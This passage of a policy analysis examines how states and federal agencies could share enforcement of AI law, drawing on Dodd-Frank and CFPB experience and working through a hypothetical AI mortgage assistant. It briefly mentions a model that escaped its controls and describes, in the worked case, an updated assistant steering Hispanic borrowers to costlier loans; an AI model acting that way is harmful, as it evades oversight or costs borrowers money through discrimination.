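The Dodd-Frank Act lets states help enforce federal consumer finance law. A state attorney general can enforce the act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. If the defendant is a national bank, the state can enforce only the federal regulations issued under the act. The state must send its complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before suing, or immediately afterward if there is no time. The Bureau may then join the case, move it to federal court or appeal the result, but it cannot veto the lawsuit.

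The federal law on children's online privacy gives states less freedom. While a Federal Trade Commission case against a company is pending, a state cannot sue the same company under that law for the same violation. This prevents duplication, but a weak federal case can delay a stronger state one.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to enforcement. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they and the U.S. attorney general could each seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary describes no duty to notify the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security and no federal right to intervene. A developer that published its audit report ten days late could owe $10 million, and if five attorneys general each sought the maximum, they could ask for $50 million. Congress could keep the extra enforcers without multiplying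 the penalties:

> A State attorney general shall send the complaint to the Under Secretary before suing under this Act, or on the day of filing in an emergency. The Under Secretary may intervene but may not end the State's case. Total penalties for one violation may not exceed the maximum in this Act, however many governments sue.

### When the federal agency withdraws

Cutbacks at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have tested Dodd-Frank's arrangement for shared enforcement since February 2025, when the Bureau's new leaders ordered staff to stop most work. In April they planned to halve the number of examinations and leave more enforcement to the states. In July Congress cut the limit on the Bureau's funding by almost half. The administration then argued that the Bureau could not lawfully draw money from the Federal Reserve while the latter was running at a loss. After a judge rejected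 that argument, the Bureau's acting director requested $145 million in January 2026.

New York took up two of the cases the Bureau dropped. The Bureau had accused Capital One of costing savers more than $2 billion by keeping the interest rate on an older account low. It dropped the case on February 27, 2025, and New York sued the bank on May 14. On March 4, the Bureau dropped a case against the operator of Zelle, a payment network, and three large banks over fraud on the network. In August, New York sued only the operator. In both cases the state sought money for New Yorkers, while the Bureau could have recovered it for customers everywhere.

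States also strengthened their own laws. In December 2025 New York extended its main consumer protection statute, which had covered deceptive practices, to unfair and abusive ones. The Bureau had withdrawn a 2022 interpretation that gave states broad power to enforce federal consumer finance laws. It could not withdraw the power Congress wrote into Dodd-Frank, so drafters of an AI law should put state enforcement in the statute rather than leave it to an agency's interpretation.

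States found it harder to replace the Bureau's examinations. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank to enforce valid state law, but cannot inspect the bank as a supervisor would. New York could read the Bureau's complaints before writing its own, but it will not have that help with misconduct the Bureau never investigates. New York also has an unusually large legal staff, so its two lawsuits are weak evidence of what a smaller state could do.

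An AI law could face the same problem if federal officials stopped reviewing developers' audits and states had no right to see them. The law could require a minimum number of federal reviews each year. If the agency did fewer, states could get the full audits directly from the developers, under the same confidentiality rules.

### Sharing incident reports and test results

Under the July bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to the under secretary, and state attorneys general who opted in would receive reports. An attorney general's office can sue, but it may have nobody who understands how a model escaped its controls. Congress could let each state name another office to receive copies of the federal reports, such as the office that already takes the state's own incident reports. The under secretary should have to send the copies immediately, because states set different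 deadlines.

Test results are harder to share. The July bill would give state attorneys general the redacted version of a large developer's yearly audit. Only the private verification organizations that assess the very largest developers would have a right to see unredacted material at any time. If a developer's public report described a model as safe for medical advice but a redacted passage recorded dangerous errors about drug doses, a state investigating the safety claim would need that passage.

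A state should be able to see confidential test results when it has an open investigation or a licensing decision that depends on them. It should name the officials who will read the results, and those officials should face penalties for leaks. Tests of weapons capabilities need tighter limits. A state that licenses hospitals does not need to know how a model helped design a toxin, and a federal statement of whether the model passed would usually be enough.

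State open-records laws could force a state agency to release information it received. Congress could make confidentiality a condition of access, and *Reno v. Condon*, a case on drivers' personal data, suggests that it could also restrict disclosure directly. Developers will also worry that giving a lawyer's memo to one agency would let plaintiffs demand it in a lawsuit. Federal banking law already lets a bank give a privileged document to a state or federal supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else, and an AI law could copy that provision.

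Information also has to travel from deployers to the federal government. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a system that renews prescriptions, and an update makes it double some doses. The report would take the following route:

1. The hospital stops the renewals and reports the failure to Ohio's licensing agency the same day.
2. Ohio records the failure in the shared registry, where other states can see it.
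3. Ohio sends the report to the federal agency within 24 hours, because the fault appears to be in the product and could injure patients elsewhere.
4. The federal agency gets technical records from the developer and tells Ohio within a week what it has found or done.

Most reports should stop at the second step. If the hospital had merely entered the wrong dose limit, Ohio could deal with the problem alone. A report should go to the federal agency when the deployer cannot fix the fault by changing its own settings, or when two states report the same failure in the same version. The federal agency's duty to reply also matters, because without it the agency could receive hundreds of reports and act on none.

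### Stopping a system at once

Federal officials have already held back AI models without a statutory licensing system. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants a clearly defined procedure instead.

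The July bill would supply much of that procedure for the worst cases. If a private verification organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order restricting the model, without warning the developer if there was no time. That order would expire after 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

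But these powers would not help with the faulty prescriptions unless the harm was catastrophic. The bill, like the state laws, sets that threshold for injuries at around 50 in a single incident, so a software update that injured 20 patients across eight states would not qualify. Each state could suspend its own hospitals' use of the system, but not until it learned of the problem, and a state without a licensing agency might not act at all.

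The bill also gives these powers to the Secretary alone, so a Secretary who refused to act could leave a dangerous model in use. States would need a way to demand an answer, and the federal agency would need a smaller power for smaller harms:

> A State may suspend a licensed use within its borders without federal approval, and shall notify the Under Secretary and the other States the same day. If a fault in an AI product threatens serious injury in more than one State, the Under Secretary may order its developer or integrator to withdraw the faulty version for up to 14 days. The Under Secretary shall answer a State's request for such an order in writing within 72 hours. The company may obtain a hearing within five days.

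Letting a state suspend only local uses reduces the risk of one governor shutting down a product nationwide, but a developer may still withdraw a product everywhere after a large state suspends it. A federal finding that a fault was confined to one hospital's settings would help other states decide whether to keep using the product. Both governments will sometimes stop a system that turns out to be safe, which is another reason for short orders and quick hearings.

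### Measuring the quality of supervision

An evaluator can start with the number of examinations per licensee. An agency that examines 100 of its 2,000 licensees a year reaches 5 percent annually, or each one about every 20 years. If it mostly chooses small employers that are easy to examine, even that rate overstates its oversight. The agency should report the rate separately for the riskiest uses, along with its number of technical staff and the share of complaints it investigates.

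Deployers also shouldn't be able to predict what examiners will check. Some banks prepared for federal examiners months in advance, but a deployer can prepare in minutes by changing its software's settings. Examiners should therefore request records from randomly chosen past dates to see what the system did then.

When a state and a federal agency review the same firms, a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose each agency passes 95 percent of firms. If each chose which firms to pass at random, they would still agree about 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an actual rate of 92 percent would be barely better than chance. The pattern of disagreements is more informative. Suppose the agencies disagreed about 16 firms and the state was the lenient one in 14 of those cases. If either agency were equally likely to be the lenient one, the probability of a split at least that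 uneven, in either direction, would be only about 0.4 percent. An independent expert could then examine those firms to see which agency was right. Someone other than the agencies should choose the firms they both review, and both should review the same version of the software.

The registry could break down the time from an incident to official action, which was 22 days in the Cruise case, by recording when the incident happened, when the company reported it, when an agency first acted, and when someone fixed the fault. These dates would help show whether the company was slow to report or the agency was slow to act. The figures must include unresolved cases, or an agency could improve its average by never finishing the slow ones.

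## A worked case of an AI mortgage assistant offered in twenty states

Mortgage lending already has state licenses, a federal minimum and a shared registry, so an AI system that talks to home buyers is a good test of the proposed division. The lender in this example is invented, along with these facts:

- It is an independent mortgage company based in Ohio and licensed in twenty states. It funds loans from its own credit line and sells them afterward.
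- It rents an assistant from an integrator for a flat monthly fee. The integrator built the assistant on a frontier developer's model.
- The assistant chats with borrowers, collects their application details and quotes rates. It handles 3,000 applications a month, spread evenly across the twenty states.
- Ten human loan originators supervise it, and each holds a license in all twenty states.

### When a conversation becomes loan origination

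The federal rule, the CFPB's *§ 1008.103 Individuals required to be licensed by states*, requires a person to have a license if she regularly takes mortgage applications and offers or negotiates terms for pay. The examples in the CFPB's *Appendix A to Part 1008* show when a human employee would need one.

| What the employee does | How the rule treats it |
|---|---|
| Explains what a debt-to-income ratio is | General information |
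| Shows the borrower where to enter her income | General help |
| Enters the borrower's details into an online application | Taking an application |
| Says the borrower could get 6.5 percent, subject to checks | Offering terms |
| Answers a request for a lower rate with a revised offer | Negotiating terms |
| Decides whether the borrower qualifies | Underwriting, which is not origination |

A quote counts as an offer even if it is conditional and the employee has no power to change the rate. The assistant does everything in the middle three rows, so a human doing its job would need a license.

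The assistant does not need a mortgage originator's license, because the SAFE Act's ban on unlicensed work covers only individuals, as does its definition of an originator in the U.S. Code's *§ 5102. Definitions*. According to HousingWire, *Examining AI-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law* (2026), a white paper the law firm Orrick wrote for the Mortgage Bankers Association, also found that the SAFE Act does not require AI tools to hold a license. It found that the Act leaves open whether a company may originate loans with no human involved.

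Chrisman Commentary's *How Does Agentic AI in Mortgage Origination Meet Safe Act Standards?* (2026) argues the opposite, that origination by a bot is unlicensed activity because a bot cannot hold a license and has no exemption. The wording of the federal act supports the association's view, since the act's ban applies to individuals and software therefore needs no exemption. But the commentary is right that examiners' silence is not approval, and a state may define origination more broadly than the federal minimum.

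Another federal rule requires loan documents to name the individual originator "with primary responsibility for the origination", as quoted on BankersOnline. The white paper concludes that lenders must therefore assign a person to every loan, and it recommends that this person stay available to the borrower and take some part in oversight. The originator needs a license from the state where the home is, which may not be the state where the borrower is using the assistant.

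The supervising originator cannot avoid the license by leaving the conversation to software. Under the CFPB's examples, a person who receives an application indirectly still "takes" it. If she also sets the terms that the assistant presents, she is probably negotiating indirectly too. But if nobody reads the applications or approves the quotes, no individual is taking applications or negotiating terms, the two activities that require a license. The SAFE Act therefore covers less as the lender automates more, until only the naming rule applies.

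That rule sets no standard for how closely the named person must supervise. Each of the ten originators in this example would have 300 applications a month. Working 160 hours a month, they would have 32 minutes per application if they did nothing else. Shetty's *The SAFE Act Line for AI Mortgage Assistants* reports that, as of mid-2026, no state had limited how many AI conversations one originator may supervise.

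Shetty runs a company that sells these assistants, so his claim that state regulators accept its method needs independent confirmation. The method is sensible. The assistant may give general information freely and collect applications under a named originator, but it may quote only terms that the originator has approved for that type of borrower, and software blocks any other quote. Shetty also warns against advertising an "AI loan officer", since examiners read the advertisements. According to the white paper, a lender could break consumer protection law by letting borrowers believe a human is overseeing an application when none is.

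### Fair lending and explanations for refusals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics. Its regulation covers every method of evaluating credit, including human judgment and scoring systems, according to the official commentary reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2025) notes that it is still uncertain how the credit laws apply to efforts to reduce discrimination in AI. Even so, the lender cannot escape these laws by blaming the integrator's software.

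A lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the assistant evaluates a borrower's income in a chat and tells her she would not qualify, the lender has treated her question as an application and refused it, so the same duty applies. But the regulation, as the copy on Lexaris shows, excludes from its definition of adverse action telling her that the lender does not offer the type of loan she wants. The lender therefore needs a record of what the assistant said and the facts behind it.

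The notice rule can miss steering. If a lender offers a borrower a costlier loan than she requested and she accepts it, the lender has not taken adverse action, so the rule does not require it to give her an explanation.

### Assigning the duties

Under the proposed division, the duties would fall as follows.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for catastrophic risks | Developer | Federal government |
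| Supply known limits and test results, and give notice of changes | Developer to integrator, then integrator to lender | Federal government |
| Block unapproved quotes, and record each quote with the model version | Integrator, under its contract with the lender | States, through the lender's license |
| Name a licensed originator for each loan | Lender | Federal government; states issue the license |
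| Review conversations and take over when a borrower asks | Lender's originators | States |
| Tell borrowers that they are talking to software | Lender | States |
| Obey fair-lending law and explain refusals | Lender | Federal minimum; states may add to it |
| Compare the offers made to different groups each month | Lender | States, through the license |
| Report serious failures | Lender to its state; state to the federal agency if the product is at fault | Both |

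The integrator is the hardest company to classify. The SAFE Act covers only individuals, but the federal rules on loan originators' pay also cover organizations, including a lender's contractors, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.36*. A regulator could argue that an integrator whose product takes applications and quotes terms is a loan originator under those rules. The flat fee in this example might not defeat that argument, since it is still payment. But it gives the integrator no reason to prefer an expensive loan, and a state could require a flat fee as a condition of the license.

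Lenders also depend on software they cannot change. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *State Artificial Intelligence Law and the Real Estate Finance Industry* points out that the association's members must often use tools from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or federal housing agencies, and asks states to leave those tools to federal officials. That is a good reason not to require the lender to test Fannie Mae's underwriting software, but the lender should still have to compare its own assistant's quotes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, have also begun telling lenders to govern their use of AI, so the lender would answer to them as well as to its regulators.

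### What the licenses would cost

A member of the Mortgage Bankers Association fears that "fifty different states will regulate us in fifty different ways", according to MBA NewsLink's *MBA Releases New White Paper on AI Framework, Best Practices*. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the cost of a new AI license:

cost = fixed preparation + number of states × cost per state

The comparison bases the fee for an AI license on what six states charge mortgage companies in their first year. The Utah Division of Real Estate's *Fee Schedule* lists $325, the Louisiana Office of Financial Institutions lists $500, the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Chapter DFI-Bkg 41* sets $1,000, and the North Carolina Office of the Commissioner of Banks' *Mortgage Fee Schedule* (2025) lists $1,250. The fees add up to $1,500 in the New Mexico Regulation and Licensing Department's *Industry Fees* and $2,000 in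 the Nevada Mortgage Lending Division's *Fee Schedule*. The average is about $1,100. NMLS charges a company another $120 for each license, so the assumed fee for an AI license is $1,200 per state.

The other inputs are guesses, with staff and lawyers costing an assumed $150 an hour.

| Arrangement | Fixed preparation | Cost per state |
|---|---|---|
| Separate state licenses | 300 hours: $45,000 | 60 hours for a different form and trial, plus fees: $10,200 |
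| Federal minimum with shared filing | 600 hours for one application and trial that every state accepts: $90,000 | 10 hours on local questions, plus fees: $2,700 |
| Single federal license | 1,000 hours for a deeper review, plus a $25,000 fee: $175,000 | $0 |

For separate licenses in twenty states, the sum is $45,000 + 20 × $10,200 = $249,000. The same calculation gives the other first-year costs.

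| Number of states | Separate licenses | Shared filing | Single federal license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **$96,000** | $103,500 | $175,000 |
| 20 | $249,000 | **$144,000** | $175,000 |
| 50 | $555,000 | $225,000 | **$175,000** |

On these guesses, shared filing becomes cheaper than separate licenses above six states, and the federal license becomes the cheapest option at 32 states. The known fees make up only $24,000 of the $249,000, and the result depends mostly on how many hours each state's review takes. Separate licenses would be cheaper than shared filing even at twenty states if each review took fewer than 25 hours.

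That is possible if AI licensing becomes routine. Thomas Law's *Understanding Mortgage Lender Licensing Costs* puts the total cost of an Alaska mortgage license at $2,255, of which only $500 is for the firm's own work. But a mortgage license does not require a trial of software. The choice between shared filing and a federal license is also close. If the federal review took 600 hours instead of 1,000, the federal license would be cheaper for ten or more states.

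The comparison excludes the lender's existing licenses because they cost the same under all three arrangements. Renewing ten originators' licenses in twenty states would cost about $38,000 a year, based on an average renewal fee of about $156 in the five schedules that list one, plus a $35 NMLS fee per license. The assistant may let the lender employ fewer originators, but those who remain would still need a license wherever the lender makes loans.

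The comparison also omits the agencies' own costs, the harm that a review prevents and the value of a state's stronger protections. Suppose a fault in the assistant raises the interest rate on a $300,000, thirty-year loan from 6.5 to 6.75 percent. Each affected borrower pays about $50 more a month, or $3,000 over five years. Separate licenses in twenty states cost the lender $105,000 more than shared filing. If the additional scrutiny spared 35 borrowers the higher rate, they would save as much over five years as the lender spent on it. A single federal license could prevent the same harm if its review were equally good, but if federal reviewers missed the fault, no state would have a chance to catch it before launch.

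### A model update that steers borrowers

In this example of a failure, the proposed division, including the shared registry, is in force. Each month, 600 Hispanic applicants qualify for both the lender's 6.5 percent loan and its 6.75 percent loan, which have the same fees. Before the update, 10 percent of them ended up with the more expensive loan.

The developer then updates the model to give shorter answers. It considers the change minor and sends no advance notice. When a borrower writes in hesitant English, the assistant now tends to present one loan instead of two, and it is often the more expensive one. The share of these 600 borrowers who take the more expensive loan rises to 20 percent.

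The integrator's filter blocks neither rate, because the originators have approved both. An originator who reads one conversation sees a permitted quote. The borrower sees an approval, and because she accepted the offer, she gets no notice explaining why she did not get a better one.

The pattern is visible only across many loans. In a month, the lender would expect 60 of these borrowers to take the costlier loan, but 120 do, which is far too many to be chance. A single state would have about 30 such borrowers, and six would take the costlier loan instead of the expected three. Chance alone would produce six or more about 7 percent of the time, so a careful state examiner might reasonably wait for more data.

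| Day | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer updates the model | The developer could delay the update, but sees no fault |
| 30 | The lender's monthly comparison finds the pattern | The lender can stop automated quotes at once |
| 31 | The lender reports to Ohio, which records the failure and model version in the registry | Any of the twenty states can suspend use within its borders |
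| 32 | Ohio sends the report to the federal agency | The agency can demand technical records from the developer |
| 39 | The agency's reply to Ohio is due | The developer can correct the model for every customer |

By day 30, about 60 more borrowers than usual have taken the costlier loan. If the license required only a yearly comparison, the number could reach 720. Federal law already requires many mortgage lenders to report rates and borrowers' ethnicity, but most file once a year, by March 1 for the previous year's loans. The monthly comparison therefore limits the harm more than any later power to suspend.

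Pooling data is the next most useful safeguard, because the integrator may supply dozens of smaller lenders, each with too few loans to detect the pattern alone. Regulators would use Ohio's entry in the registry to find the other lenders that use the same version.

The division causes its worst delay when a lender refuses to stop. The federal agency has no clear power to order the product withdrawn everywhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require a catastrophic risk, and the smaller power proposed earlier for the under secretary applies to a threat of "serious injury", which a developer would say does not include an extra $50 a month. Twenty states would have to suspend the assistant one at a time. A definition would close the gap:

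> "Serious injury" includes unlawful discrimination in credit, housing or employment, and substantial financial loss to a large number of people.

The under secretary's staff would know more about models than about mortgages, so before issuing an order on this ground, they should have a finding from a state regulator or the CFPB that the loans appear unlawful.

That finding would be harder to make than it sounds, because federal law bans steering by mortgage originators only when an originator directs a borrower to a loan because it pays the originator more. The CFPB wrote its *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2013) partly to reduce that incentive. Software receives no pay, and the originators' pay may not legally depend on the interest rate. The lender does earn more from a costlier loan, but a lender that funds its own loans is not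 an originator under this ban, so nobody in the example has clearly broken it.

Fair-lending law is a better basis for a case. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a practice can violate the Fair Housing Act because of its effects, without proof of intent. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. A state may therefore be the only government willing to act, and a license condition against unexplained price differences would give it a quicker remedy than a lawsuit.

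### If the lender were a national bank

A national bank could offer the same assistant with loan originators who only register rather than hold state licenses. The bank probably would not need a state AI license either, so its licensing cost would not rise with the number of states.

With automation, fewer bank employees might have to register. Under the rule published in the eCFR, a bank employee who has never been licensed or registered need not register if she originated five or fewer home loans in the past year. If the bank attributed most loans to a few supervising originators, other employees who handled an occasional loan could stay within that limit. The bank would still have to name an individual on each loan, follow fair-lending law and explain refusals.

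The OCC would supervise the bank's lending in all twenty states, so, unlike in the nonbank case, its examiners could see the full pattern of 120 loans without waiting for states to combine their data. But if the OCC did nothing, Ohio's only recourse would be to sue under valid state law, probably without the conversation logs that would reveal the steering.

If the bank and the independent lender used the same faulty version, Ohio could stop the lender while the bank kept quoting the same rates to borrowers in the same town. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the OCC to enter product faults in the shared registry and to answer a state's request for action within 72 hours, as the under secretary would have to do.
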